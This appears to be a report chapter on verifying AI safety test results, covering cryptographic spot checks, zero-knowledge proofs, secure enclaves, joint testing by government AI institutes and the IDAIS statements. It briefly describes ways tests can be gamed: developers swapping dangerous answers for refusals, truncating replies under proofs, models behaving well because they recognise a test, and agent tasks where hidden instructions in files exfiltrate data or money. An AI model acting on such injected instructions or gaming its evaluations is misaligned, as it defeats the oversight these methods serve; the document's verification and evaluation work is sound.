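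Evaluators and developers usually rely on contracts. The evaluator sends its questions through the developer's ordinary interface, and the developer promises not to keep them. But Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that the developer receives the questions in plain text, so even an honest developer could accidentally include them in later training data. They cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. They know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to keep its test secret.

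Spot checks of committed results, zero-knowledge proofs, and secure hardware all reduce the need for trust. The IDAIS meeting in Venice called for this kind of work, and the Singapore Consensus made secure evaluation a research priority. Rival states might use the same methods to check each other.

### Commitments and spot checks

A commitment fixes a piece of data so that its owner can't change it later. To commit to a model, the developer publishes a hash of its weights. Anyone who later has access to the weights can recompute the hash, and even a tiny change to the weights would give a different result. The hash does not reveal the weights. Test answers are short enough that someone could guess one and check the guess against the published hash, so the developer adds a random string to each answer before hashing it.

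A spot check then has six steps:

1. The developer publishes the hash of the weights.
2. The developer runs the test and records every transcript with its settings, including the seed, a number that determines the model's random choices.
3. The developer hashes each transcript, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one remains, and publishes that one.
4. The verifier picks some of the transcripts at random.
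5. The developer reveals them, along with the intermediate hashes that show they belong to the published set. With 1,000 transcripts, each needs about ten such hashes.
6. Someone reruns those items on the committed weights and compares the answers.

The verifier must choose the items after the developer has published the final hash. Otherwise the developer could run the chosen items honestly and invent results for the rest.

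If the developer falsified a share σ of the answers and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

If 5% of answers are falsified and the verifier checks 60 at random, the chance of missing every falsified answer is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the verifier catches at least one about 95% of the time. That probability is nearly the same whether the test has 1,000 questions or 100,000.

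| Share of answers falsified | Chance that 60 checks catch one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

Small shares of falsified answers matter most in safety testing. Suppose a model gives three dangerous answers to 1,000 prompts, and the company replaces them with refusals. Sixty random checks would have only about a 17% chance of finding at least one of the three, and the verifier would have to rerun more than 600 prompts to raise that chance to 95%. Spot checks are therefore good at catching a company that invented much of its results or tested a different model, but poor at catching one that hid a few bad answers.

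Whoever reruns the test needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that an ordinary customer has none of these for a closed model. An embedded evaluator could do the rerun on the company's machines, or both sides could choose a trusted third party to do it. This method doesn't keep the questions secret, because the developer already saw them when it ran the test.

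Spot checks are best at securing conduct, one of the five links between a test and a safety claim. They can also secure identity if the verifier reruns a sample of the answers customers receive and finds that they match the committed weights. They help less with reporting. The company can't edit a transcript after publishing the final hash, but it could have run the test ten times and committed only to the best run. Trask and colleagues cite a frontier lab that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer.

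### Why an honest rerun may not match

A model may give different answers when run twice with the same weights, prompt and seed. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

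*LLM-42* (2026) explains that the order in which graphics chips (GPUs) add the numbers in such sums depends on how many requests they are processing together. A model may therefore answer differently when the server is busy. The differences in the sums are tiny, but if one changes a single word, everything the model writes after it may change too. An exact comparison could then make an honest company look dishonest.

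One solution is to make the model's output repeatable. The LLM-42 system uses the model to check its own output during generation, and goes back when it finds a mismatch. Other methods accept small differences and look for large ones. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records compact fingerprints of a model's internal calculations, which a verifier with the same model can compare with its own. *DiFR* (2025) compares outputs generated with a shared seed, and can detect within 300 tokens (words or parts of words) that a provider has compressed the model to 4-bit numbers.

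Any tolerance allows some cheating, but a company that replaced a dangerous answer with a refusal would probably exceed it, because the real model would have been very unlikely to produce those words.

Verifiers can also check pieces of a calculation instead of whole answers. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate numbers and then reveals a random path through them. For a model with 7 billion parameters (weights), the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zero-knowledge proof. However, each check reveals the weights along the path, so the method is less suitable for a secret model.

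### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short, quick to check and needs no exchange of messages between the two sides. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first end-to-end demonstration of such proofs for test results on many types of model.

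The developer proves that it has weights with a certain published hash, that these weights produce certain answers to the test questions, and that the answers add up to the stated score. The process works as follows:

1. Software converts the model into a long list of equations that all hold only if every step of the calculation is correct. It also creates one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
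2. The developer runs the test in the ordinary way.
3. For each answer, the developer makes a proof that the committed weights produced it.
4. The developer publishes the proofs together, or makes one further proof that they are all valid and give the stated score. The further proof costs more but keeps the individual answers private.

A customer can later challenge the company to prove that a particular answer came from weights with the same hash as the tested model. The method can therefore verify which model was used as well as how the test was run, without anyone outside the company seeing the weights. Like spot checks, it cannot show that the company reported every run, because a valid proof of one run does not rule out others that went badly.

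The method also solves only half of the secrecy problem. A proof can hide the test questions from the public but not from the developer, which needs them to make the proof and might train on them. An evaluator could keep a test fair by sending new questions after the developer has committed to its weights, but could not safely reuse those questions on the next model.

### What the proofs cost

In 2024, proving a model's output took too much computation to be practical for any serious language model. South and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds to prove one output of a simple network with 3,600 parameters and 3.1 seconds for an image classifier with 19,800. A toy language model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes and needed a proving key of 219 gigabytes, although anyone could check the finished proof in under three seconds. A language model also needs a separate proof for each token it writes.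 Proving time depends mainly on how many operations the model performs, so an image generator with four times as many parameters as the toy language model took only 142 seconds.

Proofs still take longer for larger models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proofs for 16 tokens of text took an average of 104, 222 and 526 seconds on ordinary processors for the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

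GPUs and better methods have made proofs possible for much larger models. In November 2026 Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. The same month, Solberg described another system in *Sable* (2026) and compared it with FlashProve.

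| System | Model | Reported speed | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes for one output | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024, as reported in *DiFR* | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass through the model, after 986 seconds of preparation | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, 2026, as reported by Solberg | 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second | Yes |

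The figures come from different hardware and text lengths, so they can't be used to rank the systems. In Solberg's closest comparison, zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token. Anthropic's collaborators also proved in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that FlashProve's protocol is sound and hides what it should. They tested the software that implements the protocol but did not prove it correct.

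FlashProve's overhead is still 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). That is too much for proving every answer a company sells, but a safety test has far fewer answers to prove. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so proofs for a test with 1,000 such requests would cost about $64. Proofs for a frontier model would cost more, and an agent that works for hours produces far more text than these systems have handled. Sable's longest proof covers 16,384 tokens, and FlashProve's measurements are for passages of 1,024 tokens.

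By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, the model's top choice after a given passage. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and Solberg notes that it accepts a reply that someone has cut short. In a safety test, a company could therefore remove the dangerous end of an answer and still have a valid proof for the harmless beginning. Sable checks where the reply stops, but it does not hide the weights well enough for a closed model.

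Both systems also prove results for a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. Commercial models use floating-point numbers, whose rounding makes reruns unreliable, while these proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic. FlashProve's whole-number version chose a different top token from the ordinary model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable's 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was about 14%. Scores on general benchmarks changed little for the two other models Solberg tested, but a small change could matter more when a model is close to giving a forbidden answer. Unless the company also serves customers the whole-number version, the proof doesn't cover the exact model they use.

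Song's system avoids this by committing to the weights as the company actually uses them, then proving that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation are correct within a margin for rounding. At its default setting, however, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response without failing the check. Song chose this limit to catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, because the substitution would corrupt nearly every piece. The limit is much too loose for a safety test, where the dangerous part of an answer may be one paragraph. Lowering it to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the proof would need about 6.6 times as much computation.

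### Secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and publishes certificates for the matching public keys. The chip uses its key to sign attestations, which let outsiders check that a genuine chip is running the program they expect.

Unlike the other two methods, an enclave can keep secrets for both sides at once. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for this:

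1. The enclave starts from a published software image, creates a fresh encryption key and signs an attestation covering both.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
3. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test and produces a single overall result.
4. The chip signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
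5. When customers later use the model, another enclave checks that its hash matches the one in the log and sends an attestation with each answer.

The first four steps ensure that the test is run properly, and the fifth ensures that the model in use is the one that was tested. A public log also helps with reporting, because a company can't quietly change a result once it is logged. But the company could still run the test privately on several versions and bring only the best one to the enclave.

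The researchers tried their design on a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave ran on ordinary processors.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, same number of processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

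The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the same number of cores without one, mostly because it needed a larger rented machine. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. At the same prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

Most of that gap comes from the lack of a GPU, and newer GPUs have their own secure modes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of these modes at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Secure hardware therefore adds far less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof.

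The memory limits of the older enclaves also weakened the evidence. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. The enclave can attest that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but it can't show that they behave the same.

### Trusting the chip maker

Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, which depends on mathematics, an attestation requires trust in the company that made the chip. If the manufacturer mishandled its keys, or a thief extracted a chip's secret, someone could sign a false attestation. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to conspire to defeat a sound enclave, and that many users will reasonably consider this unlikely. A government checking a rival's laboratory might disagree, especially if the chips came from the rival's country.

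Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers. This would make the result more trustworthy, because a forger would have to defeat every chip the verifier relied on. But each extra chip also holds a copy of the model and the test, which raises the risk of a leak, because a thief needs to break only one chip.

An attestation also doesn't show that the software it identifies is trustworthy. The chip can correctly sign the hash of a program that copies the test questions to the developer. To prevent this, outsiders have to read the source code, build the program themselves and check that they get the same hash. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a similar process, with public logs that allow later checks, for services that keep customers' prompts private.

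Miller also reports that the AI marketplace OpenRouter recently disconnected three providers after researchers planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. One of the providers apparently ran its models only on secure hardware. This is a reason to check the whole service and not only the chip, although it does not show that the hardware failed.

### Google's test with AVERI and Singapore

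In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined ran a small trial of enclaves with UK AISI and Anthropic. They tested GPT-2, whose weights were already public, on five rows from a biology dataset. The trial showed that the software worked, but neither AISI nor Anthropic had a valuable secret to protect.

The first real use came in 2026, when Google let outsiders test its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private prompts. One test involved AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage co-founded, and MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. They used prompts that no model had processed, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

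In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, one party starts and pays for the enclave but gains no special power except to switch it off. Both parties check the attestation and upload their encrypted material. Each then reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved. Either may hide parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. In the test with AVERI, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers themselves.

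The pilot did not fully follow this plan. Google would have had to rewrite too much of its own software to use only approved functions, so AVERI accepted an arrangement in which it could not inspect all of the code. Google also owned the cloud in which the enclave ran, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. The evaluators had much more protection than an ordinary interface would have given them, but at several points they still had to trust the company they were testing.

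*Double Blind Evals* gives no scores for Gemini and describes no check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google's customers use, which Schnabl and colleagues had included as their last step. The pilot is good evidence that a company and an evaluator can run a test while keeping secrets from each other, but it gives the public little new evidence about the model. Half of the paper's authors work for Google, and the others belong to organisations that took part. They found that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing costs do.

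### How close the methods are to wider use

More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these methods on 17 May 2026 at the workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD). Two non-profits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, hosted it alongside a leading computer security conference. In its summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI singles out proving which version of a model is running as both technically feasible and commercially valuable. Such proof would also help the developer by revealing whether an insider had tampered with the model.

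Zero-knowledge proofs still looked far from practical for large models. Bing-Jyue Chen, who presented a tenfold improvement on earlier systems, put the usual overhead at more than 1,000 times in *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The workshop summary described real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible "in coming years". Less than six months later, Anthropic published FlashProve, which has a much lower overhead on a very large open model but is still far from real time for a commercial service.

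Secure hardware needed fewer resources but had too little memory for the largest models. The most powerful models fill several terabytes, while the GPU in Google's pilot has 80 gigabytes. A developer would have to spread such a model across many secure chips and encrypt the connections between them, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step. According to the workshop summary, current chips also offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access. A developer that keeps the chips in its own data centre could be that attacker, so outsiders might need sealed enclosures that record any attempt to open them.

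Roy Rinberg, who later worked on FlashProve, presented a prototype for handling reruns that produce answers that do not match. Other participants discussed how to record a model's inputs and outputs securely enough for someone to sample them later. The summary concludes that many of the methods were not ready to deploy at scale, and that a trustworthy system would probably have to combine several.

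### A valid proof of a poor test

All three methods can show that a particular model took a particular test, but not that the test was a good one. South and colleagues acknowledge that their proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If a developer chooses 300 easy prompts, a valid proof that the model refused them all does not show that it would refuse harder ones. A proof would still be valid if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. The methods do not establish that the test elicited the model's full capabilities or that the conclusions drawn from the result are sound.

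Keeping the test secret makes a good score slightly more informative, because the score is less likely to come from memorised answers. This is an advantage of enclaves over the other two methods.

Too much secrecy, however, can make elicitation worse. Good evaluators read a model's answers and change their approach when they notice something odd. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave releases only a total score, so an auditor could not see whether the model had misunderstood the questions or remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Google's pilot avoided this problem by letting AVERI read the answers.

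Enclaves could eventually improve elicitation if developers used them to give evaluators deeper access. An evaluator might fine-tune a model or examine its internal activity inside the enclave, while the weights stayed encrypted to everyone outside. The developer would have to approve any code that does more than query the model, and check that the results did not reveal the weights.

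## Joint tests by government AI institutes

The simplest way to check a test result is to have someone else rerun the test. Government AI safety institutes have published three joint exercises through an international network founded in November 2024. They show how hard it is for two teams to get the same score, even when both are honest and test the same model.

### The network and its new name

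The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK AI Security Institute lists them in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published after the network met in Seoul in July. China is not a member, so the network can't help the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, check each other's tests.

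The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with a *Mission statement* about agreeing on safety research, testing and guidance. It took its new name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) drew attention to the removal of "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and announced that Britain would coordinate the network.

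The new name suggests that the network will help people measure AI systems but leave others to decide whether the systems are safe. This was a smaller change than it sounds, because all three joint exercises took place before the renaming and focused more on methods than on findings about particular models.

### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They wanted to compare their methods, so they used old public tests on which leading models already scored close to the maximum. One, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. Another, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International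 Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores side by side.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (% correct) | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD2.0 (F1 score, out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, but their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to their limits on answer length and to the software that extracts the final answer from the model's text. If the limit cuts the model off too early, or the software extracts the wrong part of the text, a correct solution counts as wrong. A correction of 6.3 points corresponds to about 83 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's standard test.

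The SQuAD2.0 scores differed because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts. Britain gave the model only basic instructions, and Singapore gave it basic instructions with four examples. The US asked the model to reason first, gave it detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them. The American F1 score, which combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it gives, was 9.4 points above Britain's. None of the three had made a mistake, but if a company had set 80 as the warning threshold for a dangerous ability, the model would have crossed it only in the American test.

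The US institute also ran a general-knowledge test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the examples of reasoning the model was given were all in English, and the institutes thought examples in each language might make it reason more consistently.

### Safety rules in ten languages

The next exercise, which ran until February 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (getting past a model's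 safeguards). Members produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, though some languages had only part of the set.

Singapore ran the models in all ten languages. A third AI model and people fluent in the language each judged whether the answers were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. If the model and the people disagreed, the human verdict counted.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The report does not specify which model was which. The rates were slightly lower in most languages than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 points of the English rate. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In Japan's results, jailbreaking attempts on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. However, both models handled privacy worse in English than in several other languages.

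A high score did not always mean that the safeguards worked. Some Telugu answers were so garbled or irrelevant that the annotator marked them harmless. In French, a model passed one jailbreaking test only because it failed to decode the question hidden in the prompt. A more capable model might have understood these requests and answered them.

### How one prompt can produce different scores

One prompt in the exercise asked a model for help forging handwriting. The English word "forge" suggests a crime, but the Malay translation used *menyalin*, which means "copy", and this affected the model's response. Comparing the English and Malay scores would partly measure the translator's word choice. The meaning of some prompts also depended on the country. Canada's team pointed out that one prompt was meant to test whether a model would infringe copyright in T. S. Eliot's work, which had expired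 in Canada in 2016.

Two institutes can get different results even when they ask a model the same question in English. Models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. If the model refuses 70% of the time and each institute asks once, the chance that one sees a refusal and the other does not is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. Results can also differ if one institute tells the model to reason first or puts the safety rules in a separate message. A short length limit may cut off the answer after an opening warning and before any harmful advice.

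Finally, a model's score can depend on whether an AI or a person grades its answers. In the multilingual exercise, the most common reason for disagreement was an answer that gave a warning and then the harmful information, such as saying that forgery is illegal and then explaining how to do it. AI judges often accepted these answers because of the warning, while people rejected them. In the Japanese results for one model, the AI judge accepted 359 of 400 answers (89.8%) and the human graders accepted 319 (79.8%). In all 40 disagreements, the judge had accepted an answer that people rejected.

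Overall, the judge's verdicts differed from people's on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Korea's four human reviewers also often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. French and English annotators reached opposite verdicts on two similar answers about disabling copyright protection, because only the French annotator thought the details were specific enough to use.

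Reproducing a score is a form of verification because so many choices affect the result. If a second team follows the published description and gets the same score, the description is probably accurate and nearly complete. If the scores differ, one team may have made an error, left out a choice that mattered or tested a different version of the model. Singapore might never have corrected its score of 89.9% if two other institutes had not run the same test.

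Matching scores are still not proof that a result is correct. Two teams that use the same faulty questions will make the same mistake.

### Tests of AI agents

An exercise in July 2025 tested AI agents in two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

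For the part on fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file or website contained hidden instructions to send away private data or money. Other innocent requests were easy to handle badly, such as posting a set of messages, one of which contained a password.

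| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | about 46% | about 23% |
| Range across languages | about 33% to 57% | about 14% to 35% |

These rates are far below the conversation scores in the multilingual exercise. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to keep safe. An agent could also fail for reasons unrelated to safety, such as refusing an innocent request or being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks went wrong in execution. France's team concluded that a single pass rate for such different tasks was extremely difficult to interpret.

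With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way, so small differences between languages may be due to chance. Canada's team also found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at carrying them out. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

Automated grading was less reliable than it had been for conversations. One AI judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were usually too lenient. In one task, an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as innocent.

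### What changed the hacking scores

For the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two other open models, called E and F, on two sets of security puzzles. Cybench has 40 professional-level puzzles and InterCode has 79 easier ones. The agents made ten attempts at each puzzle, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the score.

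Most made little difference. New prompts had no significant effect, and neither did taking away one tool, because the agents usually found a way around the loss. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Temperature mattered for Model E, whose average score on InterCode fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. Model F was much less sensitive, possibly because other settings already limited the randomness of its words. (The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, an error that readers can spot because it also publishes the detailed results.)

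Repeated attempts mattered more than most of the settings. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and Model E did so on 39. An institute that reported the average success rate would therefore publish a much lower figure from the same logs than one that counted a puzzle as solved after any success. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

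Some failures were the testers' fault. In one puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. A more capable agent might have worked around these problems, but the scores may still understate what the models could do, which in a safety test could make a dangerous model look harmless.

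### How much the institutes really checked

A joint test provides independent verification only if more than one institute runs the models and the results are compared. In the multilingual exercise, Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computer set-ups, but the report does not compare their scores with Singapore's. The hacking results from the three institutes are grouped by model, so readers can't see whether the institutes agreed. The small pilot on school maths and reading is therefore still the best public evidence of how far scores differ between institutes.

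*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in the joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools, while there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. Kenya wrote new fraud and phishing tasks for the agent exercise, but according to the reports, the lead institute ran them. The published records can't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles. An institute that only translates prompts and grades answers can catch a bad translation or verdict, but it has to trust another institute's account of how the model was run.

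Adan and colleagues suggest letting each participant access the models directly and lead at least one part of the work. This would also improve the tests, since the people best able to notice errors in Kiswahili had little control over how the AI judges worked. The US did not take part in the agent exercise, and as of November 2026 Adan and colleagues had found no later exercise that had been published.

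### What members agree on

Since then, the network has concentrated on guidance. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points of agreement. Evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and check transcripts for faults. They should say whether they are measuring a model's best or ordinary performance, describe each evaluation separately, and state how uncertain the results are. Tests should take account of different languages and cultures, and non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.

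NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) turns some of these principles into instructions. It says that evaluators comparing models should always grade answers by the same criteria, but may need a different prompt for each model to get its best performance. By this standard, the American prompts for SQuAD2.0 were reasonable for measuring what the model could do, but the score should not be compared directly with one from a basic prompt.

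Evaluators who keep adjusting their prompts may fit them too closely to the particular questions in the test. The guidance therefore recommends dividing the questions into three groups. Evaluators explore with a few questions, often two to five, use 70% to 80% to improve their prompts, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% unseen until the final run. Only the last group counts towards the published score.

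Evaluators should also keep full logs from the model and any AI judge, and record the model version, the company hosting it, the settings and the exact version of the test code. A second team needs all of this to repeat the test properly. Answers may still vary slightly, even at a temperature of zero, and different hosts may run the same model in ways that change its abilities.

The guidance mainly covers automated tests of capability, which leaves out much of what matters most for safety. It excludes adversarial tests of safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, studies of how much AI helps people do harmful things, and most of the problems specific to testing agents. It also does not cover how to interpret results. The network plans to work on agents next.

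Members have not settled five questions: whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to prioritise when money is short, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI product instead of only the model inside it. Three institutes have since published suggestions. France's institute advises starting with the decision the test will inform and running quick tests before expensive ones. Singapore's recommends realistic test environments for whole products. Canada's, in a publication from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), favours as much openness as possible but would withhold dangerous details and test questions that models might learn.

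### Tests before release

The joint exercises relied mostly on open models, which suit comparison, but testing them does little to help a company decide whether to release a new model. The British and American institutes work directly with developers to inform those decisions. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the findings.

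Companies agree to this testing voluntarily, and the access they give varies. It has included systems still in development and, for Claude Mythos 5, a version without the usual cyber safeguards, which let government testers look for abilities that ordinary customers would not see. The public often learns the results only if the company or the institute chooses to describe them.

The American arrangements have become less open. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, weeks after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The following month, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the government had not published the framework. Outsiders therefore couldn't check what the tests involved or whether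 a company had met the terms.

The US institute, part of the Commerce Department, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that its staff were informally answering to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Some secrecy is reasonable in tests of hacking or biological weapons, but the network's members agreed that others should be able to repeat an evaluation from its published methods. If the American center publishes nothing, the other nine members can't check its results by repeating its evaluations unless it shares its methods privately.

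## The five statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

China does not belong to the government network, but since October 2023 Chinese scientists have met Western colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Participants published a joint statement at each of the first five meetings, and every statement includes proposals for checking whether AI systems are safe. The statements are not binding, so their effect depends on whether governments and companies adopt the proposals.

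### Who runs the dialogues and who signs

Four computer scientists founded IDAIS: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal; Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) and a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science.

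FAR.AI worked with the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), to organise the first meeting, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who worked on that meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series. The forum began as a project of FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

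Participants write the statement during the meeting, which lasts a few days. In Venice, they spent the first half of the event working on the text, then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state. In London, scientists and governance experts drafted and signed the statement within three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

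More than 20 experts came to the first meeting, but Tsinghua AIR reports that only some of them signed the statement. In their accounts, the organisers do not explain who writes the first draft or how the group settles disagreements, so readers can't tell which demands had wide support and which were compromises.

### Oxford: audits and predictions

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023. CHAI announced the result on 31 October in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), just before the British government's AI Safety Summit.

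In the Oxford statement, IDAIS (2023) called on governments to require independent third-party audits of frontier developers' information security and the safety of their models. It also called on governments to require registration of all models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies.

Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments, along with predictions of how their models would behave in outside tests and after release. Regulators could use the predictions to check how well a developer understands its model. If a developer predicts that its model will refuse 99% of dangerous requests and an outside evaluator finds that it refuses 90%, the regulator has reason to doubt the developer's other assurances, even if it is willing to accept 90%.

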